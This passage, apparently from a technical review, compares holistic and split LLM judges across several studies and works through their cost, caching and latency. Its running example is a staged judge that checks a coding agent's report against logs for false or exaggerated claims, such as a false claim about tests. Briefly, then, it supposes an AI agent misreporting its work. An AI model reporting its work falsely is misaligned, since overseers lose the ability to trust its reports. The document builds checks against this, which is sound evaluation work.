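Splitting clearly helped the smallest model and made little difference to the other two. Even the result in the first row depends on the choice of baseline, because a different single prompt also scored 0.924 with FLAN-T5-large on the 2023 queries.

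Grading a single criterion often worked as well as the full five-call method. Farzi used each criterion's grade alone as the final label, with both Llama models on all three query sets. The single grade produced a higher tau than the full method in 11 of 24 cases. No criterion was best throughout, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which one to use.

A judge can also rank search systems well while labelling passages poorly. With Llama 3 8B on the 2023 queries, the split judge gave the same label as people to only 39% of 4,412 passages. People had labelled 45% of the passages irrelevant, so a judge that always answered 0 (irrelevant) would have matched more of their labels. Most of the split judge's large errors overstated relevance. The ranking was still good because the judge overstated relevance to a similar degree for every search system.

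### Checking legal answers

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, tested a judge split by stage, which makes it the closest of these designs to the worked example. Their judge, DeCE, grades answers to legal questions against reference answers by lawyers. It has two branches with two prompts each:

| | Extraction | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | list the claims in the answer | does the reference support each claim? |
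| Recall | turn the reference's required information into criteria | does the answer satisfy each criterion? |

Each verification prompt receives its whole list in one call, so this is joint judging within a staged design. DeCE then combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one score that gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The holistic baseline's prompt was too detailed for vagueness to explain this result. It defined five grades from 0 to 4, set out six reasoning steps, named seven kinds of fault, and included the reference answer and examples of graded responses. It also told the judge to penalise missing information only if the reference marked it as required. Both judges used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human labels, however, can explain much of the result.

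Legal experts graded answers in two ways. For 100 answers, they checked whether each criterion was satisfied and whether the content was accurate and relevant, and the researchers calculated *F*₂ from those judgements. For another set, 224 answers by GPT-4o, they gave one overall grade using the baseline's rubric. The correlations with the automatic scores were:

| Judge | Experts' itemised scores | Experts' overall grades |
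|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Holistic prompt | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The paper emphasises the first column, where DeCE wins easily, but the holistic prompt wins in the second. Each judge agreed better with experts who had graded in its own format. Only one expert graded each answer, so the study can't show how closely experts agree with one another in either format, or which format better reflects answer quality.

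The choice of *F*₂ may also have favoured DeCE. The researchers gave recall more weight partly because DeCE's recall scores matched the experts' scores better than its precision scores did, and partly because a legal answer can cite a valid case that the reference omits, which makes precision a noisy measure.

Within the itemised scores, DeCE's advantage came from recall, where its correlation with the experts was 0.80, compared with 0.56 for GPTScore, a judge that rates broad qualities without checking a list of criteria. On precision, both correlated with the experts at 0.69. This fits Zhang's finding that listing the reference's claims exposes omissions.

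RAGChecker also extracts claims, from both the answer and the reference, but its correlation on recall was only 0.39. It treats all claims as equally important, whereas DeCE takes its criteria from the part of the reference that lawyers had marked as essential. Experts who reviewed DeCE's 979 extracted criteria changed 117, rejected 7 and added 20. For example, they reworded a criterion that required either of two named court cases so that it accepted any relevant case.

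### RAND's case for a single rubric

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) compared five ways of grading open-ended work. It used expert scores for school essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and agents' attempts to order DNA from a supplier. It reports that putting the whole rubric in a single prompt reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, and recommends this approach.

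That figure measures the benefit of a better model, not of splitting the task, because GPT-4.1 and the weaker baseline graders all used the same kind of single-rubric prompt. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% of the scale, compared with 34.6% for Prometheus, an older model specialised for grading. On the DNA orders, it was 3.8%, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4.1 nano.

The evidence on splitting comes from comparing methods within each model. Dev and colleagues tried two kinds, each on two of the four benchmarks. "Criteria decomposition" replaced the rubric with a set of weighted subcriteria. "List of items" kept the experts' rubric and checked one item per call. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scale, with the single rubric first:

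| Judge | Essays: single / subcriteria | Harmful requests: single / subcriteria | Biology: single / one item per call | DNA orders: single / one item per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |
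| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

Criteria decomposition did worse in all ten comparisons, only slightly on some of the essays but by 9 to 25 points on the harmful requests. Checking one item per call helped the three smaller models on biology but hurt the two larger ones, and it hurt all five on the DNA orders. The biology set has only 48 questions, so most of the differences on it could be due to chance.

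The decomposed grader probably performed poorly largely because of how it was built. OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the human rubric as a tree of criteria and subcriteria. The tree for the essays had two criteria and the tree for the harmful requests had three, with three subcriteria under each criterion. An optimisation program then chose the weights that gave the lowest error on 85 synthetic examples, which GPT-4.1 had written to match target scores and o4-mini had checked. A person reviewed the finished trees and made no changes.

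The researchers suspect that the weights fitted the synthetic examples too closely. With this design, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 9.0% on synthetic essays held out from the fitting and 14.2% on real essays. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 11.0% on the synthetic essays and 18.0% on the real ones. However, the synthetic essays may have been easier to grade, because the researchers kept only those whose score the two models agreed on.

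A weighted sum is also a poor fit for these rubrics. The essay rubric gives a low score for "one or more" serious weaknesses, so an essay with good language and structure but almost no evidence can receive a 2 out of 6. If a judge scored language 5, structure 5 and evidence 2 and weighted them equally, the same essay would get a 4.

The rubric for harmful requests has even stricter conditions. If someone asks for malicious code, a response without any code scores 0 out of 3, however much it explains. With nine equally weighted subcriteria, the same response might satisfy six and score 2. This mismatch would explain why decomposition hurt results most on that benchmark, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

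Another of their methods shows that rewriting a rubric can increase error even without splitting the task. They had a model expand the original rubric into a longer one with an expert persona, decision rules and examples, then used it in a single prompt. On the harmful requests, error rose to between 43.6% and 52.4%, and every judge did worse than with the weighted subcriteria. On the essays, most judges did about as well with the rewritten rubric as with the original, so rewriting alone is a weaker explanation for the results there. Testing the same subcriteria in one prompt would help separate the effect of the new rubric from that of splitting.

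RAND's results are therefore good evidence against replacing an expert rubric with a model-written tree and a weighted sum. They are much weaker evidence against checking one item at a time, and the study didn't test a sequence of extraction, verification and categorisation.

### The same criteria, together or apart

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch avoided most of these problems by giving each judge the same criterion texts, whether it judged one criterion per call (isolated mode) or the whole rubric at once (joint mode). They compared each verdict with the human label for that criterion, so they didn't have to combine verdicts into a total in either mode.

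The test covered 5,003 judgements on nine panels drawn from seven benchmarks, including chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and conversations. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from 2026. Testing each judge on each panel gave 27 comparisons between the modes. Accuracy was equivalent within a margin of 5 points in 16 of them, seven were inconclusive, and only four showed a clear difference.

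Two of the four favoured joint judging, both on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by people learning English, where Luna gained 5.9 points and Gemini 6.1. The other two favoured isolated judging. In joint mode, Luna lost 5.3 points on answers to everyday questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 on chatbot responses. After correction for 27 comparisons, only the two essay results passed both statistical tests, while Luna's loss passed one.

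ELLIPSE supplied nearly a third of the judgements, so it dominated the combined results:

| Joint accuracy minus isolated accuracy, in points | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine panels | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| ELLIPSE essays | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| The other eight panels | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

Without the essays, none of the differences was statistically significant. Even on the essays, joint judging may have mainly made harsh judges more lenient. Luna's scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human scores in isolated mode and 1.05 below in joint mode, while its accuracy rose only from 14% to 20%. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

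Changing the mode barely changed average accuracy, but it altered 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. To see how much of this was random variation, the researchers reran the joint prompts for about a tenth of the texts, which altered 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of their verdicts, respectively. On those texts, changing the mode altered more verdicts than a rerun did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek.

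This supports the earlier evidence of interference between criteria, but shows that removing interference needn't improve accuracy. Some verdicts changed from wrong to right, about as many changed from right to wrong, and on rating scales others moved from one wrong score to another. However, the joint runs took place eight days after the isolated ones, so an unannounced update to a model could have caused some of the changes.

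### How much the baseline explains

A split judge has an unfair advantage if its prompts contain guidance that the holistic prompt lacks. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, measured the value of such guidance without splitting anything. They asked models for a score with three levels of detail: a general request to judge quality, a prompt that named the criterion, and a prompt that also defined it and described each score. The table gives the correlation with human scores, averaged across eight datasets:

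| Judge | General request | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped most judges, while the full rubric helped mainly the two smallest. The human scores were for particular criteria, so a judge given a general request was partly scoring something else. A researcher who compares a criterion-by-criterion judge with one given a general request should therefore expect a gain from naming the criteria, apart from any effect of separate calls.

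This could explain much of DnA-Eval's advantage, which was largest where the baseline had no criteria. It also fits Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that the two modes performed almost equally once they used identical criteria. It can't explain DeCE's lead on itemised scores, because the holistic prompt there was at least as detailed. None of the studies that favour splitting varied the detail of the holistic prompt while keeping the split judge the same, so the explanation is plausible but has only been tested indirectly.

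### Whether weaker models benefit more

Farzi's results and RAND's biology results both suggest that splitting helps weaker models. A small model may miss parts of a long rubric that a larger one can apply in a single call. Hu and colleagues found a similar tendency when they split texts into claims.

In DnA-Eval, by contrast, GPT-4, the strongest of the four judges, gained the most from splitting the task, with an average of 6.0 points against 3.5 to 4.8 for the others. RAND's DNA results don't fit the earlier pattern either, because checking one item at a time worsened results for both small and large models. Evidence from several studies on the effect of model strength is therefore mixed. Strength probably matters only when the model has difficulty handling the whole rubric at once.

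Most of the evidence in favour of splitting also comes from older models. The three judges in the 2026 comparison all reason before they answer, so they could work through the criteria one by one in a single call. That might be why joint judging did so well, but Rao and Callison-Burch didn't run any of the judges without reasoning, and RAND left reasoning models out of its tests.

### What the human labels measure

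The legal study tests most directly how the type of label affects the result. Changing from itemised to overall grades reversed the ranking of the same two judges. The answers also differed between the two sets of grades, so the label type may not be the only cause, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously.

A developer could see the same reversal when judging reports from coding agents. Suppose experienced engineers mark every claim in 100 reports as true or false. A judge that checks each claim would have a good chance of matching them. If the engineers instead rate how much they would trust each report, they might give a very low score for one false claim about the tests but forgive three wrong line counts. The share of supported claims would then match their ratings poorly, even if every verdict were right. A holistic prompt might do better because it can weigh the errors as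 the engineers do.

RAND's essays show this problem, since the experts gave one overall score and the decomposed grader had to reconstruct it from parts. In the biology set, each question had its own checklist and the score was the number of items satisfied, which suits a judge that checks items separately. Splitting helped some of RAND's models on that set. The DNA orders are again an exception, so the match between labels and method does not fully explain when splitting helps.

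### Whether longer rubrics favour splitting

Splitting may help more as a rubric gets longer. RAND found some support for this in the biology answers, whose checklists had 1 to 22 items. The error from checking one item per call fell as the lists grew. But each of the longest list lengths came from a single question, so the trend there depends on very few answers.

In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, the number of criteria in a rubric didn't predict whether isolated or joint judging would do better. Isolated judging did clearly better twice, on rubrics with three and four criteria, and joint judging did clearly better twice on the essays, which had six. On conversations with about ten criteria each, none of the three judges showed a clear difference between the two modes. The panels also differed in subject, scale and difficulty, so these results don't show the effect of rubric length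 alone.

Li and colleagues varied the number of criteria. Agreement with people tended to rise as they added criteria, though unevenly, and GPT-4's agreement fell on one of the benchmarks. They always used the same direct prompt as the baseline, so the experiment shows how many criteria suit a split judge, but not whether a single prompt containing the same criteria would have improved as much. A researcher could test this by taking one set of texts with a label for every criterion, lengthening the rubric step by step, and running both the split judge and the single prompt at each length.

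## What the extra calls cost

The staged judge in the worked example needs thirteen calls, compared with one for the holistic prompt. In the estimates below, it costs between 1.6 and 9.2 times as much, depending mainly on how the developer arranges the verification prompt. The ratio is below thirteen because providers charge by the token, not by the call, and most of the calls can be short or cheap.

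### Working out the bill

Verification is the expensive stage because it is the only one that reads the log. Suppose it checks *n* claims in separate calls. Every call contains the same *T* tokens of instructions and log, plus *q* tokens for the claim itself, and the model writes *o* tokens per verdict, including any reasoning. An input token costs *a* and an output token costs *b*. Many providers also keep recently processed text in a prompt cache. If a later request begins with the same text, they charge only a fraction *d* of the normal price for it. The verification stage then costs

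$$C = a\,[\,T + (n-1)\,d\,T + nq\,] + b\,n\,o$$

The shared text costs the full price in the first call and the reduced price in the other *n* − 1 calls. Without caching, *d* is 1. Setting *d* to 0 gives the cost of a single call that checks all the claims together, since that call includes the log only once. If the model writes equally long verdicts either way, separate calls cost *ad*(*n* − 1)*T* more than a batched call.

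The table applies this to the agent's report at the GPT-5.6 Luna prices given in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*: $0.20 per million input tokens, $0.02 if cached, and $1.20 per million output tokens. The table assumes 20 tokens per claim and 200 output tokens per verdict. Extraction and categorisation add just under $1 per thousand reports. With the holistic prompt, the judge reads the log and a 500-token report, then writes 500 tokens.

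| Judge | Calls per report | Cost per 1,000 reports, 20,000-token log | Cost per 1,000 reports, 2,000-token log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic prompt | 1 | $4.70 | $1.10 |
| Staged, all claims verified in one call | 4 | $7.40 | $3.80 |
| Staged, one claim per call, log cached | 13 | $11.00 | $4.20 |
| Staged, one claim per call, log not cached | 13 | $43.40 | $7.40 |

With the long log, caching removes most of the extra cost of separate calls. With the short log, the ten verdicts account for much of the cost in every staged version, so batching the claims saves little once the log is cached.

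The verification prompts shown earlier would not get the cached price, because they put the claim before the log. A cache can reuse only the text up to the first difference between requests, which here comes after a few lines of instructions. Moving the log above the claim would reduce the cost from $43.40 to $11.00, provided the developer sends one claim first and waits for the reply, so that the log is in the cache when the other nine requests arrive. Judges can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so it would be sensible to check that the new order doesn't make the verdicts worse.

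### What separate calls cost in practice

The three LLM judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* assessed 1,021 texts on a total of 5,003 criteria, once with a call for each criterion and once with a call for each text. In the table, the figure for one criterion per call comes first:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,003 / 1,021 | 5,003 / 1,021 | 5,003 / 1,021 |
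| Input tokens (millions) | 12.1 / 3.9 | 11.0 / 3.7 | 11.2 / 3.7 |
| Output tokens (millions) | 0.87 / 0.57 | 3.30 / 2.33 | 4.25 / 2.94 |
| Cost | $1.84 / $1.01 | $20.59 / $11.52 | $4.18 / $3.40 |
| Ratio of costs | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

Sending 4.9 times as many requests less than doubled the cost, and accuracy was about the same in both modes. The cost ratio for DeepSeek is the least reliable, because the researchers used an intermediary that sent the two sets of requests to different mixes of suppliers. At DeepSeek's own list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

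The cost increase was small mainly because output tokens are expensive and the judges produced many of them in both modes. A judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion, whether or not the criteria share a call. Separate calls led to more reasoning, about twice as much for Luna, but total output rose by only 41% to 51%. Output accounted for 56% of Luna's bill with separate calls and 68% with joint ones.

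Caching also lowered Luna's costs. Every request for a single criterion opened with fixed instructions of about 1,600 tokens. The texts were short, so these instructions made up most of each prompt, and 79.7% of Luna's input tokens came from the cache. Without caching, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as its joint ones. No cached tokens were reported for Gemini, yet its separate calls cost only 1.79 times as much as its joint ones.

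The prompts put the criterion before the text, as the verification prompts do with the claim and the log. Luna's cache therefore covered only the fixed instructions on all but three requests, and the researchers paid for the whole text again with each new criterion. They paid more than the ordinary input price of $0.20 per million tokens, because OpenAI charges $0.25 to store new text in Luna's cache. Based on the published token counts, this uncached input cost about $0.61, or a third of Luna's bill, so putting the text first could have saved at most that much.

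The ratio won't be 1.8 for every judge. For Gemini, it ranged from 1.33 on medical conversations, which had an average of two criteria each, to 2.47 on chatbot dialogues, which had an average of ten. The texts were also much shorter than a typical agent's log. For the 20,000-token log with no caching, the formula gives a ratio of 6.6 for the verification stage alone.

### Paying for evidence

Searches also add to the cost of a judge that has to find its own evidence. Fan and colleagues measured the time and cost of judging ten responses with about 120 claims. Their staged judge took roughly as long as an OpenAI model with built-in web search and was about as accurate, but cost about a third as much. The searches cost about $0.11, or a tenth of a cent per claim, and the rest of the cost came from GPT-5 mini, the model behind the staged judge.

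Both judges gave verdicts on individual claims, so the comparison shows the value of gathering evidence more cheaply but doesn't show the value of splitting the response into claims. The staged judge can also spend less on searches for easy claims than SAFE, the third judge in the comparison, because its number of searches isn't fixed.

Even at these prices, Fan and colleagues didn't check every claim in their benchmark. In three of its four subjects, they used 100 conversations and sampled five claims from each response, which limited the work to 1,500 claims per model and subject. That sample is large enough to estimate how often a model makes false claims. Sampling would be a poor way for the developer to save money, because checking only five of the ten claims in the agent's report would leave a 22% chance of missing both false ones.

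The prompt for judging code also saves work by telling the model to look for invented packages, installation commands and functions, and to stop looking for each kind of error once it has found one example. A developer who rejects any report with a false claim could similarly stop checking at the first "contradicted" verdict, but the agent would then get an incomplete list of what to correct.

### Cost and delay

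Splitting a task can make a judge faster even as it becomes more expensive. Once extraction has produced the list, the developer can send all ten verification calls at the same time. Categorisation of a claim can't start until its verdict arrives, so the total time is

$$t = t_{\text{extract}} + \max_i\,(t_{\text{verify},i} + t_{\text{label},i})$$

where the labelling time is zero for claims that verification accepts. If every call takes four seconds, the thirteen calls take 52 seconds in sequence but only 12 seconds with parallel verification and categorisation. Sending the first claim alone to fill the cache raises this to 16 seconds if the claim that goes first is true.

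A parallel stage takes as long as its slowest call. If each call has a 5% chance of taking more than 20 seconds, and the delays are independent, a stage of ten calls has a 40% chance of taking that long. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports delays of this kind. DeepSeek's median time to assess a text on its whole rubric was at most 30.1 seconds on each set of texts with rating scales, but one in ten requests on the essays took more than two minutes.

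*Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (2025) reports a small experiment in which a judge scored answers to MT-Bench questions on six qualities, either in one call or in six parallel calls. The parallel calls reduced the median time by 38% but used 241% more input tokens and 140% more output tokens. At Luna's prices, without caching, they would cost about 2.6 times as much as the single call. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, so we don't know whether the extra output made the scores more accurate.

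Each parallel call produced about 210 tokens, compared with 518 for the single call. If time depended only on output length, the time saving would have been closer to 60%. The shortfall probably comes partly from waiting for the slowest of the six calls and partly from the fixed time that any request takes.

Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send per second, and a panel of judges reaches that limit sooner. Three judges checking the ten claims would need 30 verification calls. Autorubric, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, sends these calls in parallel while keeping to each provider's limit. A system that makes many calls can still be inexpensive. In one training experiment, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to grade a model's answers on about seven criteria each, for about $12 in total. The size of the training run implies roughly 95,000 verdicts.

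### Other ways to spend the money

A developer who can afford a staged judge could instead run a holistic prompt several times. Some providers return several answers to one request and charge for the input only once. With the 20,000-token log, a cached staged judge costs $11.00 per thousand reports, which would pay for eleven answers per report from the holistic prompt.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026), of the evaluation company Composo, measured how repeated scoring affects a judge's accuracy. The study used 1,753 questions, each with one correct response and three incorrect ones. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 1 to 10, and it got a question right only if the correct response scored higher than the other three. One method averaged eight scores per response, and another added a sentence of guidance to the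 prompt. For mathematics, for example, Lail told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer.

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score (baseline) | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score, added sentence | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores, added sentence | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores | 79.2% | 1.2 |
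| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores, added sentence | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight scores | 71.4% | 0.4 |

The added sentence gained 3.0 points at almost no extra cost, so it is an obvious thing to try before splitting a judge into stages. Most of the benefit from repetition came from the first few scores, and three scores from GPT-5.4 reached 78.4%. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because Lail requested them together and paid for the input once.

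The gain from repetition comes partly from how Lail counted ties. The baseline tied on 353 questions and got no credit for them. Averages of eight scores rarely tie, so the number fell to 77. If both judges had received credit for half their ties, the gain would have shrunk from 9.8 points to about 2. This adjustment is rough because some ties may not have included the right response. Lail also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the gains may differ for judges that reason first.

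Repetition helped much less when Rao and Callison-Burch tested it on 480 labels for chatbot conversations. Taking several answers from the same model raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2.0 to 4.1. They ran each version only once, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The benefit may also be smaller because a label is either right or wrong and doesn't have to beat three others. The verdicts on the agent's claims are also labels, so this result is probably the better guide for the developer.

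The choice of model mattered more in that test. Gemini 3 Flash got 60.4% of the labels right, compared with 51.0% for GPT-5.4 nano and 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. A panel of all three got 57.1% right, which was less accurate than Gemini alone, and it cost more.

Above a certain level, switching to a stronger model can be an expensive way to improve a judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judging with GPT-5.6 Terra cost about eight times as much as judging with Luna, a model from the same family. Splitting Luna's prompt by criterion less than doubled the cost. In Lail's test, eight scores from the mini model beat a single score from the full model by 7.5 points at nearly the same price, though the ties again inflate the difference.

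### Escalating only the doubtful cases

A compromise is to use a cheap judge for every item and send only its doubtful verdicts to a more expensive judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev gave all 5,003 verdicts for $0.063, about 1/29 of what Luna cost with separate calls. It was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

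By sending Jev's less confident verdicts to an LLM, the researchers could match the best LLM judge for under half its cost on seven of nine sets of texts. But no combination beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 1.5 points unless the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the test data. The LLMs tended to make the same mistakes as Jev. They repeated 96.0% of its most confident wrong answers, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

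Lail tried using disagreement among the mini model's eight scores to decide when to use the full model, but more variable scores were only weakly associated with errors (a correlation of −0.13 with correctness). One version used those scores to decide how many calls to make to the full model. It reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while averaging the mini model's eight scores reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. A version that blended both models' scores did better than eight scores from the full model on the data used to tune it, but worse on new questions.

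Splitting a judge lets the developer escalate a single claim to the stronger model instead of the whole evaluation. When the LLMs in the Jev experiment judged whole rubrics, the savings shrank, and only four sets of texts still cost less than half. On one set of chatbot replies, 38.1% of the verdicts were doubtful, but they were spread across 81.9% of the replies, and each of those replies needed a full request.

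A long log limits the saving even when claims are checked separately. Suppose the developer sends two of the ten claims to Terra, whose input and output tokens cost ten times as much as Luna's. With the 20,000-token log cached after the first call, those two checks cost about $49 per thousand reports, compared with $100 for all ten, because Terra has to process the full log at least once. Sending only the log entries that Luna cited would be cheaper, but Terra might then miss evidence that Luna had overlooked.

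### What the record is worth

The staged judge also produces a record that a person can check. In the worked example, the developer can compare the claim about importing 1,200 records with the log entry for the timeout without reading the rest of the log. This saves time, which matters because the two students took about ten hours to validate the web-search judge on just ten responses. A reviewer should still check some supported claims as well as the contradicted ones.

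Evidence is more useful than an explanation for checking a verdict. Autorubric requires a reason with every verdict, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these reasons are rationalisations after the fact and can't replace human review. A log entry is easier to trust because code can confirm that it exists and a person can decide whether it contradicts the claim.

Itemised verdicts can also help improve the system under evaluation. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch had Llama 3.1 8B write reviews of ten scientific papers from a vague one-line instruction, and graded the reviews on ten criteria. They gave the failed criteria to a second model, which rewrote the instruction, and the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. When a different model graded the reviews, the score rose less, from 0.58 to 0.74. They didn't test feedback from a holistic judge, which might also have helped. The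 developer could likewise tell the coding agent which statements in its report were false.

Saved results from each stage make later changes cheaper. If the developer splits "exaggeration" into two labels, the staged judge repeats only the two categorisation calls, at about $0.34 per thousand reports. A holistic prompt that assigns the labels must process the log again, at $4.70. After ten such revisions, the cached staged judge would have cost a total of $14.40 per thousand reports, and the holistic prompt $51.70. Saved results save much less when the verification prompt changes, because the developer can reuse only the list of claims. They save nothing when the extraction prompt changes, unless some claims stay the same.
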